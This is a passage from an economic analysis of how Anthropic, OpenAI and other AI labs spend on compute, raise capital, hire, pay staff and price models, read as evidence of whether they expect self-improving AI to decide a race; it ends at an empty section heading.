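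OpenAI's plan depends more on growth and on its partners. In July it expected revenue to rise from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, and to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in over the period. That shortfall was $27 billion smaller than it had projected in May, even though its planned compute spending was well above February's target. Stan explains that partners finance much of the building, so not all of the spending appears in OpenAI's own cash flow.

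There are also limits to how much partners will commit. Patrizio (2026) reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that Nvidia considered guaranteeing up to $250 billion of the financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, but cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion. When suppliers carry this much of the risk, OpenAI's spending is weaker evidence of what OpenAI believes. The suppliers don't need to believe in takeoff either, because Nvidia and Broadcom profit from each chip they sell and can do well whichever lab wins.

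OpenAI's revenue forecast is better evidence. It reaches $350 billion in 2030, a tenfold increase in four years. That would be extraordinary growth for an ordinary company, but a lab that had won a decisive race in 2028 would expect to earn far more. The plan makes sense without takeoff, though OpenAI's leaders may privately expect more than the forecast shows, because the company prepared it for a computing deal and people negotiating such a deal prefer numbers that sound achievable.

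Resale gives only limited protection. When the SEC asked SpaceX about its dependence on Anthropic, the company answered that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was so scarce. That is true during a shortage, but if AI revenue disappointed everywhere, every lab and cloud company would be trying to rent out spare chips at the same time.

### What selling shares shows

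Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. The sale raised more than $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The sale beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

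Selling shares seems at first hard to reconcile with a belief that the winner will take all. If Anthropic's leaders thought they had a one-in-four chance of a prize worth $40 trillion, they would value the company at $10 trillion, and they would be selling shares for less than a sixth of what they believed the shares were worth.

The sale could still make sense if the money did enough good. Let *V* be what the existing owners think the company is worth without the new money, *P* its valuation after the sale and *C* the cash it raises. The owners keep a fraction 1 − *C*/*P* of a company that is now worth *V* + *mC*, where *m* is the value that each dollar raised creates. They gain if

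*m* > *V*/(*P* − *C*)

If *P* is $1.5 trillion and *C* is $81.3 billion, an owner who thinks the market price is about right needs each dollar to create just over $1 of value, while one who thinks the company is worth $10 trillion needs about $7.

Seven dollars for one may not be a lot in a race. Anthropic's owners gave up about 5.4 per cent of the company in the sale. If the money raised the company's chance of winning the prize from 25 to 26.5 per cent, they would come out ahead, whether the prize was worth $4 trillion or $400 trillion. Cash could plausibly make that much difference by paying for more compute or carrying the company through a slow year. The sale is therefore only weak evidence that the owners did not believe in an enormous prize. It is better evidence that they were not sure of winning with the money they already had, since otherwise they would have had no reason to share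 the prize.

The timing and the choice of shares over debt are a little more informative. Anthropic already had nearly twice the cash it needed for the next year's compute commitments. Leaders who expected the company's value to multiply within that year would have preferred to wait, or to borrow more at 9 per cent. They would still have had good reasons to sell, since debt makes bankruptcy more likely and investors might not be willing to buy later. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares began trading as American stock indexes hit seven-month lows, and still closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day.

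Existing holders supplied less than 3 per cent of the shares in the offering and the company supplied the rest, under the terms that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out the day before pricing. Existing holders may have kept their shares because they expected the price to rise, but some had already had other chances to sell. The new investors don't appear to have paid as if a decisive victory were likely. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a buyer who thought the company would be worth $40 trillion if it won and nothing otherwise would have been paying for a less than 4 per cent chance of victory.

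## How computing power is divided between research and customers

A lab has to divide its chips between developing new models and serving customers. This choice is one of the most direct tests of its beliefs, because a chip earns nothing while it is being used to develop the next model. In its registration statement, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and says that demand has historically exceeded what it had available, as Gan notes in the paper on safety research. A larger research share has therefore often meant less compute for customers who were willing to pay. The pool isn't perfectly fungible, however, and Anthropic warns that if its needs change, it may hold infrastructure that suits them poorly.

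### Amodei's argument for about half

Amodei told Patel that a lab orders its compute first and has a target for dividing it, but that demand then decides how much is left for research. He illustrated this with round numbers. A lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of it serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half goes to research. Leaving out staff and other costs, the lab makes $50 billion. If each $1 of compute for customers always brings in $3, other levels of demand give these results:

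| Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |

The lab's revenue covers its compute bill as long as the share of its compute used for research is smaller than its gross margin, the fraction of revenue left after paying for the compute that serves customers. Here the gross margin is two thirds.

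A lab could end up in the first row because it had too few customers, or because it turned away $60 billion of business to do more research. Its accounts would look the same in both cases, but only the second would show that the lab expects a lot from research. An outsider therefore also needs to know whether it turned customers away.

Patel thought that if more compute speeds up progress, a lab that believes in fast progress should put more than half its compute into research and give up the profit from serving customers. Amodei replied that research has logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability. Raising research's share from 50 to 70 per cent multiplies research compute by only 1.4, and he thought the lab might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel answered that even with diminishing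 returns, another genius could be worth a lot.

In Amodei's example, the extra $20 billion of research compute would cost the lab $60 billion of revenue. If compute triples each year, as he estimated for the industry, a lab that raised research's share of its compute to 70 per cent would reach a given level of research compute 3.7 months sooner. That would be a bad deal for an ordinary company. But if the lab therefore automated research 3.7 months sooner, and automation made it work ten times as fast, it would make as much progress in those months as in 37 months at the old pace, and $60 billion might seem cheap. Similarly, in Gan's racing model, labs would not settle on giving half their compute to research if takeoff lasted less than about 13 months.

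Logarithmic returns also don't lead to half by themselves. Suppose a lab puts a share *x* of its compute into research, which it values at *A* ln *x*, and values serving customers at *B* ln(1 − *x*). Its best choice is

*x* = *A*/(*A* + *B*)

Amodei called a 50 per cent share of compute for research a stylised fact, and committed only to "not 5%, not 95%". He said that a lab with no customers could not raise money or buy next year's compute, and that a lab that did no research would fall behind and lose its customers. A lab that gave research and customers equal weight would choose his 50 per cent. If it put three times as much weight on research, it would choose 75 per cent, and it would need 19 times as much weight to choose 95. Amodei's argument is therefore good against the extremes, but it doesn't explain why the weight on research wasn't higher, which was Patel's question.

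Amodei also expects the industry to settle at a research share of half once growth slows. In another of his examples, set during the current boom, a lab earns $4 billion from a model that costs $1 billion to run and spends $10 billion training the next one. The lab loses $7 billion, and 91 per cent of its compute spending goes to research. When Patel pressed him on diminishing returns, Amodei said he meant the returns after a lab is already spending $50 billion a year. Anthropic's entire compute bill was running at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so by Amodei's reasoning its research share could still be well above half.

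### What the accounts show

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated how OpenAI divided its computing spending in 2024, using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. That brings training and research to $5 billion, or about 74 per cent of the total. Counting only $1 billion for research would make the share 69 per cent, so the assumption doesn't matter much. The documents date from September 2024 and rely on projections for the last quarter. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

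Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, the kind of work for which automated researchers would need compute.

The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research fell to about half in 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Gan cites. Epoch AI reported that the amount still grew, to a projected $9 billion. It also reported that OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At that level, OpenAI would spend less on research than in 2025 only if the research share fell below 18 per cent.

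These figures imply that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes leaked audited accounts that show OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion. OpenAI was therefore doing more research than its customers could pay for, and investors covered the difference.

Anthropic's research share, by contrast, seems to have risen. Gan cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 60 per cent for 2025, based on press reports of Anthropic's finances, including the company's own projections. Using firmer figures from the registration statement, Gan calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and 27 per cent in the first half of 2026.

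The 2026 figure fits the 85 per cent margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the gross margin for the first half, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion serving customers who paid it $16.3 billion. That is 27 per cent of the $8.9 billion compute bill reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Both figures probably come from the same filing, so the match confirms little beyond the arithmetic.

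| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | Research and training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Research and training |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Research and training |
| Anthropic, 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

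Anthropic's 73 per cent is not directly comparable with OpenAI's half, because it includes free users and Anthropic's own use of Claude. All the shares include some safety research, though this was only about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026. The two figures from Anthropic's accounts are lower limits, so the true increase could be larger or smaller than 11 points.

As talk of self-improvement grew, the share of computing power used for research fell at OpenAI and probably rose at Anthropic. OpenAI's share fell in 2025, before the boldest claims of 2026, and the company has not published a split for that year. The amount of research compute grew quickly at both companies.

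Anthropic's figures fit poorly with Amodei's claim that demand decides the split. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute spending was less than four times as high. The share of compute for paying customers seems to have fallen, although demand that strong should have raised it. This was possible because Anthropic earned far more from each dollar it spent on serving customers, which left it free to choose how to use its added compute. It used much of that compute for something other than serving them.

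That choice may have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. Each dollar spent on compute for paying customers brought in at least $6.70. The next customers would probably have paid less, but even a third as much would have brought in $2.20 per dollar. If such customers were waiting, Anthropic acted as if a dollar of compute was worth more than $2.20 in its other uses, the largest of which was probably research.

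But a lab could value research this highly without expecting takeoff. Patel pointed out in February that a lab that stopped training models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins to competitors with better models. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz connects this to a period when its models compared less favorably with its rivals'. A company that loses business whenever its models fall behind has to spend heavily on research.

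### When chips run short

When computing power is short, a lab can limit its customers' usage or make its researchers wait. Anthropic's subscriptions come with usage allowances, and customers pay up to $200 a month for larger ones, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Customers complain publicly when a lab tightens these limits, but outsiders don't see the experiments it postpones, so customers appear to bear more of the shortage than they do.

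A lab that expected self-improving AI to decide the race would limit its customers' computing power before its researchers'. In Amodei's account, research runs short instead, which an ordinary business would allow if it thought a delay of a few weeks would do no lasting harm.

Anthropic avoided some of this choice in the third quarter of 2026 by spending more on compute. It relied on the $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute that Rijo reported, and its total compute bill rose 78 per cent in three months, from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47 per cent. Anthropic can move its chips between uses, so the bill doesn't show whether the extra compute went to customers or research. But Anthropic also cut prices that quarter, as Sacra notes, and lower prices attract more requests. A lab desperate to free chips for research would more likely have raised prices.

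Labs can also switch chips between customers and research by time of day. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Suppose customers use every chip for eight hours a day and 40 per cent of the chips for the other 16. They use 60 per cent of the compute overall, and the lab can use the remaining 40 per cent for research without turning any customers away. Research at quiet hours costs the lab almost no revenue, so it is much weaker evidence than research at peak hours that the lab believes self-improving AI will decide the race. Anthropic's 73 per cent is also weaker evidence for this reason, because some of that compute may have had no buyer at the time.

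### How revenue now can pay for research later

Customers also pay for future research. Suppose a lab starts with $100 billion of compute, earns $3 for each $1 of compute it gives to customers, and spends all of that revenue, its only income, on the next year's compute. The table shows the lab's total research compute over time, in billions of dollars, by the share of compute it gives to research every year.

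| Research share | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 93 | 225 | 503 |
| 50% | 50 | 125 | 238 | 406 |
| 80% | 80 | 128 | 157 | 174 |

The lab at 80 per cent has done the most research after one year but is barely ahead after two. Then it runs out of money, because it earns only 60 per cent of what it spends. Of these three shares, half is the best for a race that ends in three years, and 30 per cent is the best for one that ends in four. A lab at 30 per cent could therefore be just as convinced as the others that the race will have one winner, but expect it to take longer. By this reasoning, a lab that needed revenue and thought it had a few years should cut its share from three quarters to half, as OpenAI did.

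The closer takeoff is, and the more money a lab has, the less this justifies a low research share. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. If Anthropic can raise whatever it needs for next year's chips, it loses little future research by turning away a customer today. But investors were willing to provide the money partly because revenue was growing so fast, so Anthropic could not turn away very many customers.

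### Research that looks like inference

Labs use some inference for their own research, such as when a researcher asks a model to write and run an experiment. Outsiders can't see how much inference goes to research, but this use is growing quickly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026.

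The usual measure could become misleading if AI took over most of a lab's research, because much of the lab's research compute would then go to running models instead of training them. An estimate that counted all inference as customer service would show the research share falling as the lab came closer to self-improvement. Anthropic's accounts avoid this problem by separating out paying customers, but they still group Claude agents that design experiments with free users.

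Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run the labs' models on their own chips for their own customers and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that it is debatable whether to count this compute as the lab's, and that the lab may be unable to move it to research. Counting it would lower the research share, but leaving it out gives better evidence of what a lab believes, because a lab can't choose to do research on chips it doesn't control.

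## Hiring and pay

A lab that expected to automate its research within a year or two should hire few junior researchers and few salespeople to build long-term business. But it should pay almost anything for the people who could help it automate research before other labs do.

Suppose a junior researcher costs a lab $1 million a year, including chips and senior colleagues' time. If the researcher contributes nothing in the first year, $1 million worth of work in the second and $3 million a year after that, the lab breaks even after two and a half years. A lab that thinks AI will be doing this work within 18 months should hire someone more experienced or not hire at all.

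The calculation is very different for a star researcher. In Gan's racing model, with three evenly matched labs and the baseline contest strength, finishing a month sooner raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 35.0 per cent. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, that month is worth about $17 billion, and a single day about $550 million.

### Headcounts and hiring plans

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has stopped hiring.

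| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 85 | 375 |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 770 |
| End of 2024 | About 940 | — |
| March 2026 | — | 4,500 |
| September 2026 | About 5,300 | — |
| End of 2026 | — | 8,000 (planned) |

*The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* (Pasricha) gives the 2023 figures, and *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (Ward, 2026) gives the later ones for Anthropic. Anthropic's workforce grew about 3.5-fold in 2023, threefold in 2024 and about 2.7-fold a year since then. Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, so this gradual slowdown isn't evidence that AI has replaced people Anthropic would otherwise have hired.

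In November 2024, Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring to keep the quality of new staff high, a reason any company might have. It had grown quickly from about 300 people to 800, then reached 900 to 950 over the next few months. The workforce has since grown more than fivefold.

Revenue has grown much faster still. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at $6.6 million, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million. Revenue per employee can be this high for reasons other than AI doing the work of missing staff. Nvidia sells expensive chips that other companies manufacture, and Anthropic has help with selling, with nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 coming through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

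OpenAI's reported hiring plans fit poorly with what Altman has said. At a town hall in January 2026, he said that OpenAI would slow its growth in staff dramatically because AI would let it do more with fewer people. He didn't want to hire aggressively and then find that the company needed far fewer employees. A lab that expected automation should reason this way. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of the year, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. If it was right, either Altman changed his mind or OpenAI would otherwise have hired even more.

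Alphabet doesn't publish a separate headcount for Google DeepMind. Even if it did, the number would be hard to compare with the others, because Google's existing sales staff can sell the lab's models.

These hiring figures are weaker evidence against a belief in automation than they seem, because a lab can dismiss staff more easily than it can get out of a data-centre contract. Meta froze hiring in its AI division in August 2025, after a summer of heavy recruiting, and cut about 600 AI jobs that October. Staff also cost much less than compute. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported that Anthropic spent that amount on staff in the third quarter of 2026. This was a tenth of its revenue and equal to about a sixth of its compute bill. A lab unsure whether automation will arrive in one year or five can hire for the later date and dismiss people if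 it comes early.

### Which jobs the labs are filling

Total headcounts combine researchers with sales staff and lawyers, so the mix of jobs should be more informative. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to put most of its new staff into product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI also wanted more specialists in "technical ambassadorship", who help businesses use its tools. The newspaper did not give numbers for each group.

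Job advertisements provide a little more evidence. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a small service that tracks job boards, counted 749 open positions at OpenAI in 33 teams on 21 August. The ten oldest advertisements were all for researchers and engineers, and the oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been up for more than three years. An advertisement that old is probably a standing invitation to apply, so it doesn't show that OpenAI is struggling to fill a particular job. Still, OpenAI was looking for software engineers at a time when AI was writing much of the industry's code.

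OpenAI has also advertised for someone to work on the risks of self-improving systems, at a salary of $295,000 to $445,000. In the advertisement, quoted by Schlak (2026) in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, OpenAI warns that "we may need to scale rapidly" to deal with such problems. The advertisement suggests that OpenAI takes self-improvement seriously. But one salary is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, and would be worth paying even if OpenAI thought the danger unlikely.

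There is less evidence about junior staff. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, said in 2025 that he was focusing on experienced engineers and hesitant about entry-level hires. This matches the prediction for a lab close to automation, but also the much weaker belief that coding tools already do the simple tasks companies used to give beginners.

Sales hiring alone is a poor test, because a good salesperson pays off quickly. According to Rijo, by 30 September Anthropic had about 250 customers that had each brought in more than $10 million over the past year. If half of that revenue is left after paying for compute, one such customer covers a year's pay for an average Anthropic employee in about three months. A lab that expected takeoff next year would still hire someone who could win that customer.

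The labs also have room to sell much more. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and these customers spend less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on it. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Any software company with this much demand would add sales and support staff.

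Hires whose benefits take years to arrive are more informative. OpenAI has more than 120 employees in Ireland and has announced at least 450 new jobs there, including 200 alongside an Applied AI Lab in Dublin, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin*. It has also recruited ServiceNow's global marketing chief and the head of Google Cloud's worldwide partner programmes (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). Executives like these build reseller networks and corporate relationships, which are worth most to a company that expects to serve the same customers for years.

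A lab that expected a fast takeoff with one winner would have little reason to make these hires. They fit a slow takeoff better, or a fast one after which customers stay with their suppliers. The evidence is moderate at best, because OpenAI doesn't have to fill the jobs it announced, and a few hundred jobs are a small part of its plans.

In December 2026, however, OpenAI asked its staff to focus on raising revenue soon instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). A lab that thought its market was about to be upended would make this choice, because new users of a free product may take years to become profitable. So would a lab preparing to sell shares to investors who want to see revenue, and the headline links the request to OpenAI's IPO.

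### Meta's offers and the price of a star

The contest for researchers became famous in the summer of 2025, when Meta set out to staff a new superintelligence lab. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the lab. Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff this was misleading because only a few leadership roles could attract such sums and the offers were not simple signing bonuses.

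Meta has not confirmed the largest individual packages. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years. The Wall Street Journal reported an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if Meta's shares did extremely well. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch turned Meta down at first but joined in October 2025.

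Such offers can be explained as ordinary investments, though they look like the behaviour of a company that thinks a few people will decide the race. Meta planned capital spending of up to $135 billion for 2026. A package of $1.5 billion over six years costs $250 million a year, less than 0.2 per cent of that. If a researcher can make the data centres even slightly more useful, by finding a better training method or stopping a failed project early, the pay is worthwhile even without a takeoff.

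The offers were also far below what the racing model would justify. At $550 million for each day saved, a researcher who brought the finish forward by a month would be worth more than ten times the largest reported package. Meta could still have believed the winner-take-all story, because nobody can tell in advance which researcher will save a month, and an employer only has to beat the next best offer. High pay is therefore very weak evidence of which belief an employer holds, and so is the fact that it wasn't higher.

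Amodei said in July 2025 that Anthropic would not raise individual employees' pay to match Meta's offers, because that would be unfair to colleagues who were just as good. A lab willing to pay almost anything for the right people would have made exceptions. But Amodei also said that many of his staff had refused to even talk to Meta, so Anthropic may have lost little by sticking to the principle.

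Meta's spending did not quickly put it in the lead. By March 2026 it had delayed its next model after the disappointing tests mentioned earlier, and some of its recruits have since left. OpenAI hired a leading researcher, who appears on Haranas's list, from Meta's superintelligence lab. In September a researcher whom Meta had reportedly recruited for more than $1 billion left after one year, according to Kabir. This suggests that hiring a few stars cannot replace an experienced organisation, which makes it less likely that a handful of people will decide the race. The recruits may still have been important, however, since a new team may need more than a year to build a competitive model.

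High pay has spread well beyond star employees. Kabir calculates that Anthropic's staff cost an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter, or almost $1.3 million a year. The true average was probably higher, because the calculation uses the headcount at the end of the quarter and Anthropic was still hiring. Much of the cost is in shares. Ward reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's stock-based pay rose by $1.9 billion from a year earlier and its cash pay by $510 million.

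### Vesting and share sales

Labs usually hand over shares in stages, a process called vesting, and employees who leave early lose the shares that have not vested. If a package of more than $1 billion vested evenly over six years, someone who left after one year would give up more than $830 million. Actual schedules vary, and the terms of the package Kabir mentions are not public.

A lab that expected to automate research in 2027 could still offer contracts that run to 2031, because long vesting schedules cost it little. If it no longer needs a researcher, it can usually dismiss them and stop the vesting, unless the contract forbids that. The employee takes more of the risk, so one who expected to be replaced soon should ask for money up front.

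In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had stopped requiring new employees to stay for six months before their first shares vested. This helps with recruiting, since new employees no longer risk leaving without any shares if the job goes badly. It also makes quitting slightly easier. A lab worried above all about losing its researchers in the final year before takeoff would more likely have offered big bonuses for staying, so the change looks like a response to competition for staff.

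Employees' share sales could show what insiders think. In February 2026 Anthropic arranged for current and former staff to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Sacra. By November investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, although part of that increase came from issuing new shares. Employees who sold gave up a large gain, which people sure of an imminent victory would not have done.

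But selling some shares is sensible even for an optimist. An employee might have all her wealth in company shares and value each doubling of that wealth equally. If she thinks the shares have a one-in-four chance of rising tenfold and will otherwise lose half their value, she expects them, on average, to almost triple. She should still sell about 58 per cent of them, because if she keeps them all, a fall would halve her entire wealth.

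Selling would be irrational only for someone with a much more extreme belief, so we can infer little from these sales. Keeping shares when there is a chance to sell them is somewhat better evidence of confidence. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, although the company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. This suggests many expected the price to rise, but they could have expected that from ordinary revenue growth.

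### Leaving a supposed winner

A researcher who leaves a leading lab may know more about its prospects than any outsider. If the lab is about to win a decisive race, leaving means giving up unvested shares that could become far more valuable. In the earlier example of Anthropic's share sale, an insider saw a one-in-four chance of a $40 trillion prize when the market valued the company at $1.5 trillion. To that insider, $10 million of unvested shares would be worth about $67 million. Someone who gives them up for a start-up doubts that the prize is so large or so likely, expects to make more from the start-up, or isn't mainly concerned with money.

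But people who leave generally keep their vested shares. A researcher with $50 million of vested Anthropic stock can start a rival company and still become enormously rich if Anthropic wins. Going public makes leaving easier, because staff can eventually sell their shares on the market. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that AI company listings could make many employees very wealthy, and people who have enough money can work on what interests them.

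Some researchers have started or joined companies devoted to self-improvement. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had both worked at Google and Anthropic, founded Ricursive Intelligence to build AI that would design chips for training better AI. The similarly named Recursive Superintelligence wants to build an AI that sets its own research questions and learns from each round of answers. Its founders include Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and Richard Socher, who had already built several AI companies, so neither is a clear example of someone leaving a lab expected to win the race.

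Clune gives self-improving AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving within two years and a 50 per cent chance within five. Those odds leave time for a start-up, which needs a few years to build anything. Someone who expected Anthropic or OpenAI to build self-improving AI in 2027 and then take an insurmountable lead would have little reason to found a competitor in 2026, except perhaps to sell it to one of them. These founders clearly believe that AI will automate research, but their decisions suggest that they don't expect the current leaders to shut out everyone else.

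Joining a leading lab is also weak evidence that a researcher believes in takeoff. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak in June that he was about to start at OpenAI. He also said that self-improvement still depended on people, because AI can't yet set its own research goals or reliably check its own results. A researcher like him has a reason to join OpenAI no matter who wins the race, because it offers enough compute to work on those problems.

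A few well-known departures can also mislead, because people who stay rarely make the news. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of the employees it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. OpenAI then had far more customers and was the more obvious favourite, so many of those who left evidently didn't think they were giving up their only chance to win. Some of the imbalance reflects how fast Anthropic was hiring, and some of those who moved cared more about safety than about winning.

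Anthropic relies on such motives. It warns investors that staff who joined for its mission may leave if they think it no longer lives up to its values (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its registration statement also creates a class of employee stock that has no financial value but carries a vote on certain matters. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. A researcher who thought Anthropic would shape the future might stay for that influence despite a better offer elsewhere.

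Google DeepMind has gone further to stop its researchers from helping rivals. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of its staff in Britain had agreements barring them from working for a competitor for up to a year after leaving, on full pay. Paying researchers not to work makes sense only if what they know is valuable and will soon be out of date. If research ran ten times as fast, a researcher who spent a year away would miss ten years of progress at the old pace. The practice therefore fits the belief that a lab can protect its lead by keeping its methods secret. But hedge funds do the same with departing traders, so it is only modest evidence that Google DeepMind expects that lead to be decisive.

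## Prices, access to models and sales to rivals

A lab that expects its best model to win the race should keep that model inside the company, or at least away from anyone who could use it to catch up. It should also hesitate to sell chips to rivals. Its prices are weaker evidence of what it believes, because competition and falling costs push prices down either way.

### Falling prices and wide margins

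Labs charge software developers by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. The table shows what Anthropic charged per million tokens for its leading models.

| Anthropic model | Released | Text the model reads | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (selected partners only) | April 2026 | $25 | $125 |
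| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |

The partners' price comes from Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, and the last two prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Prices fell by two thirds in 2025, rose fivefold with the first model of a more capable class, and fell by about two thirds again within eight months. OpenAI also cut the price of its o3 model by 80 per cent in June 2025.

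Ordinary competition explains much of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Anthropic's Fable 5 at a third of the cost, according to The Decoder, and Chinese labs were pushing down the prices of less capable models. Customers were also complaining about cost, which Altman called "the most fair criticism of AI so far" in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). And the models were getting cheaper to use. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's test results and safeguards, reports that the new model matched or beat Fable 5 on coding tasks at roughly half the cost per task.

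Selling below cost would be more revealing, because it pays off only if customers stay for years. Anthropic does not seem to do this with its paying customers as a group. The accounts described earlier imply a margin of about 85 per cent on those customers in the first half of 2026. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of only about 44 per cent for the second quarter. Subtracting Anthropic's whole compute bill, including research, would leave 45 per cent of first-half revenue, so the two margins may differ mainly in how much research is treated as a cost of sales.

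OpenAI also earns more from paying users than it spends on running models for them. The Information reported that about 70 per cent of this revenue was left after those costs in October 2025, up from 52 per cent at the end of 2024. OpenAI still made an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, but much of its spending went on research and free users.

A lab might also set low prices to collect data. OpenAI and Anthropic can train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, but by default they don't train on what business customers send through their APIs. A lab that wanted data would therefore make its consumer app cheap or free. The price cuts in the table were for developers, so data collection is a poor explanation for them.

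High margins are harder to interpret. A company that maximises its profit sets its price *P* so that

(*P* − *C*)/*P* = 1/ε

where *C* is the full cost of serving one more request and ε is the percentage of sales it loses if it raises the price by 1 per cent. Suppose a request sells for $1 and uses 15 cents of compute. If ε is about 1.2, $1 is simply the most profitable price. If ε is 2, the best price is only twice the full cost, so charging $1 makes sense only if the lab values that compute at 50 cents, more than three times what it paid. It might do so because it expects a lot from research, or because other customers are waiting for the same chips. An 85 per cent margin could therefore come from loyal customers, a shortage of chips or a strong belief in self-improvement.

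Anthropic was short of chips. The Decoder reported that it had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, but instead let subscribers on the more expensive plans use up to half of their already reduced allowances on the model. Those on the cheaper plans got a one-time credit of $100 and then had to pay developers' prices. The Decoder thinks competition from GPT-5.6 Sol probably changed Anthropic's mind. If so, Anthropic gave up scarce compute to avoid losing subscribers, which is a strange choice for a company that expects research to decide the race within a year or two. Fable 5.2 is also available on the cheaper Pro plan.

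### The limited release of Mythos Preview

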